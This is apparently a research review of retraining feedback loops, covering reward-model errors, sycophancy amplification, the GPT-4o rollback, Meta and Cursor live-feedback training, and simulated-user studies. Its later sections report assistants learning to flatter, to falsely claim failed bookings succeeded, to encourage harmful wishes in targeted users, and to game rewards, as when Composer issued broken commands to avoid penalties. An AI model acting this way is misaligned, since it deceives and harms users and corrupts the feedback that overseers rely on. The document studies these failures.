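Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with a real image generator and simulated users, whose tastes followed the drift formula with an adaptation rate of 0.01. Each round, the model generated 10,000 pictures, a selection rule with a sharpness of 5 kept 5,000, and the model trained on those, either alone or mixed with real photos.

When the curated share was 100% and users initially liked only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially liked only cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data and a 10% curated share, the classes stayed close to even in both cases. That 10% share is about a billion times the proof's limit at this sharpness.

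The stable runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If 90% of the training data is reference data split evenly among ten classes, each class makes up at least 9% of the total. Selection affects only the remaining 10%, so no class can exceed 19%, whatever users want.

| Curated share | Range that mixing alone allows for each class | Airplanes in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0–100% | Over 95% |
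| 50% | 5–55% | About 50% |
| 10% | 9–19% | Close to 10% |

At a curated share of 50%, airplanes' share of the output came close to the maximum that mixing allows, which fits the equations. For ten fully distinct classes, a sharpness of 5 and very many candidates, the equations have only one equilibrium until the curated share reaches about 43%. At 50%, the loop can settle with all classes equal or with any one class at about half of the output.

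The experiments also barely tested how preferences drift. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, users' tastes can move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds, and moving halfway would take 69. The airplane lovers and the cat lovers therefore still had very different tastes when the runs ended. The results are consistent with a single shared equilibrium, but the runs were too short to reach one. In another test, Wei and colleagues raised the adaptation rate to 0.3 with a curated share of 100%. This slowed the airplanes' takeover at first, because users' taste for them faded while the output was still mixed. As airplanes became more common, the taste returned and the takeover resumed.

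The trained generator also responded to selection much more slowly than the theory predicts. In theory, the share of airplanes would rise from 10% to 94% in a single round at a sharpness of 5. At a sharpness of 1, it would pass 90% by the fifth round, but the generator stayed close to balanced for all 20. Keeping half of all candidates and fine-tuning only briefly each round may explain some of this difference. Because the response can be this slow, a run that looks stable after 20 rounds could still be drifting.

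A second type of image generator followed the same pattern but reached only 58–59% airplanes after ten rounds, in each of three runs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was tested on news articles in four classes. When simulated users started out liking sports, the share of sports articles rose above 90% in ten rounds. The text results were less tidy than the image results, because GPT-2 produced an uneven mix even when it trained only on evenly split reference data, and the proportions fluctuated from round to round.

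### Choosing which reference data to collect

A company that has to pay for reference data might collect only the kinds that are in danger of disappearing from its model's output. Wei and colleagues gave each class a cost, from 1 for an airplane or automobile to 30 for a frog, and looked for the cheapest mix of reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output. The simulated users again started by liking only airplanes.

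| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target at two thirds of the cost of the even mix that also met it. It was about 24% each frogs, horses, ships and trucks, plus a few automobiles. Reference data make up a third of each round's data, and 24% of a third is 8%, so they alone supply the required share of each protected class. This holds whatever users like and whether or not the loop has a single equilibrium, so it still holds at a curated share of 67%, where the convergence proof doesn't help. Nearly all of the cost is for the 400 pictures of each protected class per round.

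The saving comes from abandoning the other classes. The designed mix has no birds, cats, deer or dogs, and nothing in the method prevents them from disappearing. To use the method for an assistant, a company would have to list in advance every kind of answer it wanted to keep, and it would need a model that reliably reproduces its training mix. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce its mix. Even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for this, the designed mix for news articles produced 14% world news against a target of 15%, and it cost more than twice as much as an even mix that produced 12%.

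### Users who adapt strategically

The users in these models drift without meaning to, but real users also change their behaviour on purpose, for instance by rewording a request until it works or by no longer asking for things the assistant does badly. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues) analyses a simplified model in which users adapt strategically and their prompts reveal only part of what they want. The company retrains *greedily*, meaning it always does what looks best on the data so far and never tries something just to learn from it. Users and the AI have the same goal, so neither flattery nor a drive for engagement can explain a bad result.

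In every version of the problem, retraining still has some chance of settling on a poor outcome because nobody tries the alternatives. Suppose an assistant could learn to build good spreadsheets, but its first attempts are bad. Users stop asking for spreadsheets, so the next version gets no feedback on them and stays bad at them. Users are right not to ask this assistant for spreadsheets, and because they don't ask, the company has no reason to change it.

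In some versions, the outcome is strictly worse than the starting point, even without an unlikely combination of numbers. If both sides knew everything and took turns making their best move, no move could reduce a payoff they share, so the decline presumably comes from learning on limited data. For example, an assistant might start out good at spreadsheets but disappoint its first few users by bad luck. If they stop asking for spreadsheet help and later versions train only on other requests, the skill could fade without anyone learning that it was worth keeping.

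The right reference data would help here, since a company could keep spreadsheet tasks in the training set even if nobody asked for them. Waiting for users to experiment is less promising. *Bandit Social Leaning Dynamics with Exploration Episodes* models people who learn from one another's experiences and each make a short series of choices. They mostly choose whatever already looks best, and they explore too little for the system to discover good alternatives reliably.

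Dissatisfied users can also switch to a rival, which changes the data each company receives. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied several platforms that learn only from the people who choose them, in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. They found cases in which standard learning methods almost surely lead to models that perform arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole, even though a good model for everyone exists. For example, an assistant that suits programmers slightly better could attract more programmers, learn mostly from them and become worse for everybody else. Its ratings could remain excellent because the people it serves badly would be using other assistants.

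## Does retraining the reward model correct its errors or entrench them?

An assistant that writes bad spreadsheets may stay bad at them because nobody asks for any. Similarly, a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those people have already rated. Training pushes the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, many of which are unlike any that people have rated. Companies hope to fix the resulting mistakes by collecting ratings of the new answers and retraining the reward model on them.

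Whether retraining corrects a reward model's error depends on the kind of error. A *prediction error* is a wrong guess about how people would rate an answer, and new ratings can expose it. A *rating bias* is people's tendency to give high ratings to answers that serve them badly. New ratings contain the same bias, so a reward model that predicts them perfectly also learns the bias.

### The case for fresh ratings

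In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers trained programs to play Atari games using a reward model that learned from choices between short clips. When they collected choices only at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and it had no choices between clips of these rallies to learn from. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

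Assistants have the same problem at high scores, because the answers that training makes common were rare when people gave their ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced repeated rounds of rating and retraining to deal with it, according to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

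Wolf and colleagues simulated four such rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, they used it to compare pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained much smaller reward models on the results. In the first round, a policy that moved too far from its starting point got a negative score from the large model but still scored well on the small one. By the fourth round this collapse had disappeared, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the two models' scores remained.

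Training each new reward model on all the choices so far worked better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting the policy each round also helped. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the policy exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving new data.

This is good evidence that fresh ratings reduce prediction errors. It says nothing about rating bias, because the stand-in's choices were correct by definition.

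### How a bias enters the reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces a rating bias through training in two stages. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The paper studies the case where the user believes something false. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can. Some answers agree, and others correct the mistake.

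In the first stage, the reward model learns from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly and comparisons are unlimited, agreeing answers outscore correcting ones on average by the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs. If raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, it scores about half a point higher.

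Strong preferences affect the reward more than a count of wins would suggest. Suppose the answer that agrees with the user has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but a 1% chance in the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours the answer that corrects the user.

A reward model that fits its raters imperfectly can also hide or reverse their bias. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average misfit of two percentage points could cancel a bias of up to 0.22 in log-odds, equivalent to raters choosing agreement 55.5% of the time. Any larger bias would always show up in the reward.

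### How training enlarges it

In the second stage, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and a smaller τ means harder training. Let p be the share of agreeing answers under the starting policy. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing answers that this policy writes, and M₀ the average over its correcting answers. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

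p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. This depends on which group has the higher average score when training is weak, but a few very high scores can determine the result when training is strong.

The table shows this for a policy that starts with 30% agreeing answers. In the middle column, every agreeing answer scores half a point higher than every correcting one. In the last column, correcting answers score 1 and most agreeing answers score 0, but 5% of the agreeing answers are charming enough to score 4.

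| τ | Agreement after training, constant half-point lead | Agreement after training, a few charming answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 90% |

In the last column, agreeing answers score only 0.2 on average. A company that compared averages would conclude that its reward model discouraged agreement, and light training would seem to confirm this. But training harder on the same reward model would make the assistant agree with almost everyone.

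The formula describes one round. If fresh ratings contain the same bias, the retrained reward model gives agreement the same lead, and the reference policy determines whether the effect accumulates. With a half-point lead and τ = 1, agreement stays at 41% in every round if the company keeps the original reference. If each new version becomes the reference for the next, agreement reaches 84% after five rounds and 98% after ten. The increase in this example comes from applying the same bias each round, not from the reward model getting worse.

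### Measuring the bias in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They added a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the rate was about the same for the largest reward model as for the smallest.

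They also drew several answers at a time from a separate assistant and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and more accurate on the other prompts. After reinforcement learning, that assistant was more sycophantic overall than before.

The size of the measured lead is less certain. The instructions to support the user probably also changed the tone of the answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some of the lead may come from reward models giving higher scores to an encouraging style.

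Deployment feedback might contain more of this bias than hired raters' choices do. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat is likely to prefer an answer that agrees, and in deployment that person rates the answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, but they haven't tested it. Independent raters wouldn't remove every source of bias, since they may also prefer an answer that supports the user's belief, even when they don't share it.

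### The smallest correction that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = τ·ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is smaller than M₀

If the lead is a constant half point, λ is also half a point. In the example with a few charming answers, λ is 0.30 at τ = 1 and 1.5 at τ = 0.5, so a company would have to recalculate it whenever it trained harder. They prove that this penalty keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

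The penalty guarantees only that agreement with false beliefs won't rise, so an assistant that starts out agreeing with 30% of them may still agree with 30% afterwards. Using one penalty for all prompts is more practical, but it only keeps average agreement from rising. The company also needs a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and an assistant trained against that program may learn to agree in ways it misses. The researchers didn't test the penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

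### Training as a leader–follower game

Retraining can also fail even when people's ratings are accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat repeated training as a Stackelberg game in which the policy, as leader, produces answers and the reward model, as follower, then fits people's ratings of them.

Let θ be the policy's weights and ψ the reward model's. J(θ, ψ) is what training maximises, the average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Retraining on ratings of θ's answers produces the reward model ψ*(θ). A small change in θ then has a total effect of

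dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ψ)·(dψ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the gain in reward if the reward model stays fixed. The product after it is the gain or loss from changing the next reward model, which changes because different answers produce different training data. Ordinary training follows only ∂J/∂θ.

The missing term matters most where the reward model overrates an answer. Ordinary training makes that answer more common because its current score is high. Including the term would make training favor the answer less, because people will rate it and the next reward model will score it lower. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure that can result from leaving the term out *alignment collapse*. The policy keeps moving to answers the reward model overrates, and by the time new ratings have corrected one error, it has moved on to another.

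They also prove that a loop can settle on a bad answer. Suppose a reward model adds up weighted features of an answer and initially gives accuracy and a confident tone equal weight. The policy then raises both equally, so every answer that people rate is as confident as it is accurate, and the ratings can't be used to tell which quality people like. Retraining can raise or lower the two weights but keeps them equal. For small enough updates, the loop converges to an answer worse than the best answer that is equally accurate and confident. If there is no penalty on the reward model's weights, its score for that final answer is exactly right, so a company that compared scores with ratings would find no error.

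### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, puts an approximation of the missing term back. When the reward model learns by squared error, the corrected score of an answer is

r + c·g·(U − r)

Here r is the answer's current score, U is its true value to people, and c sets the strength of the correction. The number g, which is never negative, measures how strongly a rating of this answer would change its own score. If c·g is one half, an answer with a score of 3 and a true value of 1 drops to 2, while one with a score of 2 and a true value of 2.5 rises to 2.25. The policy would now favour the better answer.

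This version needs U, which a company doesn't have. If c·g were 1, the corrected score would equal U, so experiments that supply U partly test the benefit of telling the policy what people want. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a *lookahead* version that doesn't need U. It uses the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models to estimate how far the score still has to move.

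The lookahead correction is zero once the reward model stops changing, so it can't correct a loop that has already converged on the wrong result. It also can't fix the example with accuracy and confidence, where every reward model weights the two features equally. Real policies vary their answers at random, which gives people a chance to rate an accurate but hesitant answer.

The toy experiments used the version that knows U. In one, an "answer" was a list of 50 numbers, and people cared about only three of them. Ordinary training increasingly used the other 47, which kept the reward model's score high while the true value fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the ideal answer. In a second experiment, with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training approached the ideal and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it.

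In that second experiment, ordinary training worked much better when the reward model had more *capacity*, meaning it could represent more complicated preferences. Widening the network's two layers from 32 units each to 256 largely eliminated the collapse. Training on the entire history of ratings also brought the policy close to the ideal, which is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding about keeping old data. Increasing the number of recent ratings from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. A company worried about collapse could therefore try using a larger reward model and training it on all past ratings before changing how it trains the policy.

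### The language model test

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a small assistant, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 rounds. In each round, it generated eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, using either corrected or uncorrected scores. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and another. A frozen copy of the original Llama model served as the *oracle*, supplying the "true" preferences. A separate language model judged the trained assistants' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

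| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the oracle vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the oracle vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the relevant one for a company, but it is weak. If each tie counts as half a win, lookahead's win rate falls to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method was also trained only once. On the 59 questions designed to deceive the model or invite sycophancy, lookahead won 21 comparisons and lost 17, which is too few comparisons to show a difference.

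The oracle's preferences also had little to do with people's. It scored an answer higher the more probable its wording was under the original Llama model. The correction using the oracle may therefore have won partly because it kept the assistant close to that model, which wasn't included in the comparison. In some of the published examples, the corrected assistant avoided a false statement by saying that it couldn't provide the information. The lookahead estimate did correctly identify, in about 93% of cases, whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer relative to the oracle.

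### Influence on the reward model and influence on people

Gauthier and colleagues want foresighted training, which takes account of the policy's effect on what the reward model learns. This might seem dangerous, because a system that takes account of its effect on people can gain by changing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns that an agent that maximises a reward while still learning it from a person could manipulate that person and so change what it learns.

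The conflict goes away once we distinguish the reward model from the people who rate the answers. Suppose the reward model is trained with squared error and can raise or lower all its scores together. At the best fit, its average score on the policy's answers equals their average rating, because otherwise shifting every score would improve the fit. A policy trained with the full missing term would therefore maximise the ratings its answers will actually get, instead of the current reward model's scores. As long as people would rate any given answer the same way whatever the policy did, the policy could gain only by writing answers that they rate more highly.

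If people's ratings also respond to the policy, it can gain reward by changing their taste as well as by influencing the reward model. In the earlier agreeableness example, if optimization accounted only for the policy's effect on the reward model, the policy would match users' current taste each round and settle at the stable level of 1.33. If optimization also accounted for the policy's effect on users' taste, the policy would go to 2, where users rate it highest only because it has made them fonder of agreement.

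*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a safe condition in which the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. A process meets the weaker condition of being *unriggable* if the agent can't push learning towards the reward function it prefers. When learning is riggable, an agent may choose a policy that is certain to lower its reward under every reward function it is learning about. Gauthier and colleagues assume that people's preferences are outside the policy's control, but user adaptation breaks that assumption.

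The lookahead correction can't distinguish between the two kinds of influence. Suppose the score of a flattering answer rises from 1.0 to 1.2 after retraining. The correction gives that answer a bonus, which is appropriate if the old reward model underrated it but speeds up the drift if users have grown used to flattery. A company could check which explanation is right by asking people who have never used the assistant to rate the same answers.

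### When the ratings themselves are biased

Foresighted training also assumes that ratings reflect what is good for people. In the earlier example, the correction lowered one answer from 3 to 2 and raised another from 2 to 2.25. The arithmetic would be the same if the lowered answer were an unwelcome truth that people rated 1 and the raised one were flattery that they rated 2.5. In that case, the reward model's prediction errors had offset users' bias toward flattery, and the correction would make the flattery score higher than the truth.

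A larger reward model makes collapse less likely because it predicts ratings better, but it also learns any bias in them more accurately. Keeping every past rating helps only if the old ratings were less biased than the new ones.

A company could use foresighted training against prediction errors and the agreement penalty against rating bias. It would have to recalculate the penalty for each new reward model and find out from a source other than ratings which of its users' beliefs are false. This is feasible for factual beliefs, such as those about muscle and fat, but much harder when a user asks whether their novel is ready to send to publishers.

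## What happened when assistants were trained on their users' ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began withdrawing it four days later. Meta and Cursor have also described training products on live feedback, in enough detail to compare the gains with the side effects.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished by Friday. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

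The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores a correction one point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the correction. In a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

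OpenAI's checks didn't prevent the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight. The A/B test was a weak check here because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people should do well on a test that counts thumbs-ups.

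In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them later, after a short test has ended. But OpenAI noticed the problem within a weekend, partly from user feedback, so a larger audience may have mattered more than a longer test.

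The episode is good evidence that ratings can favour agreement and that an A/B test can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about how assistants and users change each other over repeated retraining. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with the same update minus the thumbs signal, so we have only the company's judgement that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also withdrew the version before anyone could measure a second round of feedback and retraining. Users who got used to flattery might have rewarded more of it, or they might have tired of it and pushed the next version away from it.

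### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta AI

Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. They trained three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
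|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it doesn't directly measure how useful people found the answers. Safety scores fell as well.

With the heaviest weight on hearts, the assistant received about 280 more hearts per million replies, and 20,800 more of those replies contained "bye". People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye early. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it repeatedly wished them well and said "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and had a more cheerful tone.

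The reward model had seemed reliable before this test. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Its predictions of hearts were largely right during the test too, since hearts did go up. The problem was mainly what the previous section calls a rating bias, because people do give more hearts to goodbyes.

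Since the three versions differed only in one weight, the test shows that optimising for hearts caused these changes. The 28% rise in hearts is well beyond what chance would explain. The 9.7% rise at the lower weight is less certain, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many prompts. The test also covered only one round of training, so it can't show whether people would have stopped giving hearts to an assistant that kept saying goodbye.

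### Eight releases on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Nie and colleagues ran a week-long test of each of the eight versions of Meta's chat characters released after the public launch. They measured *engagement breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and *engagement depth*, how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions increased both. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

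If the loop had been approaching a fixed point in engagement, the gains should have shrunk with each version, but the largest gain in breadth came from the seventh of the eight releases. Meta was also adding features, so this isn't evidence of a runaway loop either. For example, letting the characters generate pictures on request increased breadth by 1.7%.

The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Training had pushed the policy into answers that the reward model overrated, and the A/B test exposed this prediction error. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

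Emoji use also rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, then fell after the company changed its annotation guidelines and training data. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting and convergent, but staff made the corrections after monitoring a dozen measures of style and quality. This shows that people can steer such a loop, but we can't tell where it would have gone without them. The share of replies with positive sentiment, which nobody tried to reduce, kept rising, from about 45% in the first version to 60% in the fifteenth. Seven of those versions came before the launch, so public feedback can explain only part of the rise.

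Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. As with hearts, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common. Users also tended to skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs scored long answers above clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model could therefore predict ratings well from the activity alone, regardless of the reply's quality. The researchers still used predicted thumbs to help select which replies the next version would be trained to imitate.

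Another experiment found that habits can pass between versions without any rating. The researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations, and deployed assistants write half of those turns. In the one-line rule from the first section, this copying adds to the feedback strength b even if users' tastes never change.

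### Coding tools, where people keep or delete the result

Programmers rate a coding tool without meaning to, because they either keep its code or get rid of it. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

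0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy does best by staying silent whenever that chance is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions per request as before, with far fewer unwanted ones in the way.

With this reward too, a model that stops making a certain kind of suggestion gets no more feedback on it, much like the assistant that nobody asks for spreadsheets. Optimising heavily for acceptance could also favour a large number of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub therefore began counting how many characters of an accepted suggestion stay in the code, and a newer model increased that number by 20%.

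Jackson and colleagues report that training Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, on live feedback made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both rewards. Without the correction, the second problem would have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code.

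Meta AI asked fewer questions after training on hearts, and Composer asked more after training on edits. Neither reward depended on whether a question would help.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with live users, because people who need working code soon notice when they don't get it. That seems right for a programmer whose tests fail, but someone whose assistant overpraised their business plan may not find out for a year, long after their thumbs-up was added to the training data.

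### Experiments on simulated users

Companies can't responsibly test on real people how far an assistant would go to please a vulnerable user, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the assistant on that round's best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Their training method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly.

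| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after making it | To leave out the drawbacks |
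| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme until the ratings levelled off. The process therefore converged on an assistant that users rated highly even though it harmed them.

In another test, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred good advice. Even when those who rewarded it made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. It told the two groups apart by hints in the conversation about what sort of person the user was. So even an assistant with the same weights for everyone can drift for some users and not for others, if their messages reveal which group they belong to.

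Such targeting is hard to detect. With 2% of users affected, the assistant's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were indistinguishable from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even at 75% of the total, had little effect on the behaviour but improved some test scores. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant started talking people out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

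Williams and colleagues designed the conditions in which harmful behavior was rewarded, so their experiments don't measure how many real users would reward it. Their simulated users also rated by the same rules in every round, so the results show the effects of repeated training on biased ratings when users don't adapt between versions. The same team got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which real people judged answers to factual and coding questions, and training made the model better at misleading them.

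In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect with a milder reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from an automated judge that followed written criteria. They picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, models agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when training emphasised these values than when it played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values could raise or lower the rate of inappropriate agreement. The extreme behaviour in the 2024 experiments was probably due in large part to how generously the simulated users rewarded it.

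### Do people really prefer to be flattered?

How much flattery a real feedback loop would produce depends on what people reward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues describe two experiments in detail in their 2025 preprint. In one, participants read a made-up dispute and an AI's reply. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic assistant or one willing to disagree.

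The sycophantic assistant made people more confident that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Yet in both experiments they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Each participant used only one kind of assistant, so these ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, looked for the same preference in three public datasets of people's choices between answers. An automated grader placed each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. The last column covers only conversations in which the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that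 the grader judged wrong.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap | Gap when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

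The overall preference for agreement is modest. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is also justified. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets, and people should prefer an answer that confirms a true statement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

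This finding and Cheng and colleagues' result can both be true if people mostly reward agreement when it is deserved, but also reward it when they have treated somebody badly and want to be told they didn't. For their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which most people thought the user was in the wrong. The last column of the table comes closest to that situation, and there the Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement.

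Of the raters in these datasets, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like an assistant's users, since they ask their own questions and pick the answer they like. They favoured agreement more when the stakes were higher, with the gap rising from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, the gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. A company that replaced paid raters with its users' own choices might therefore get more pressure towards agreement in the conversations where mistakes do more harm.

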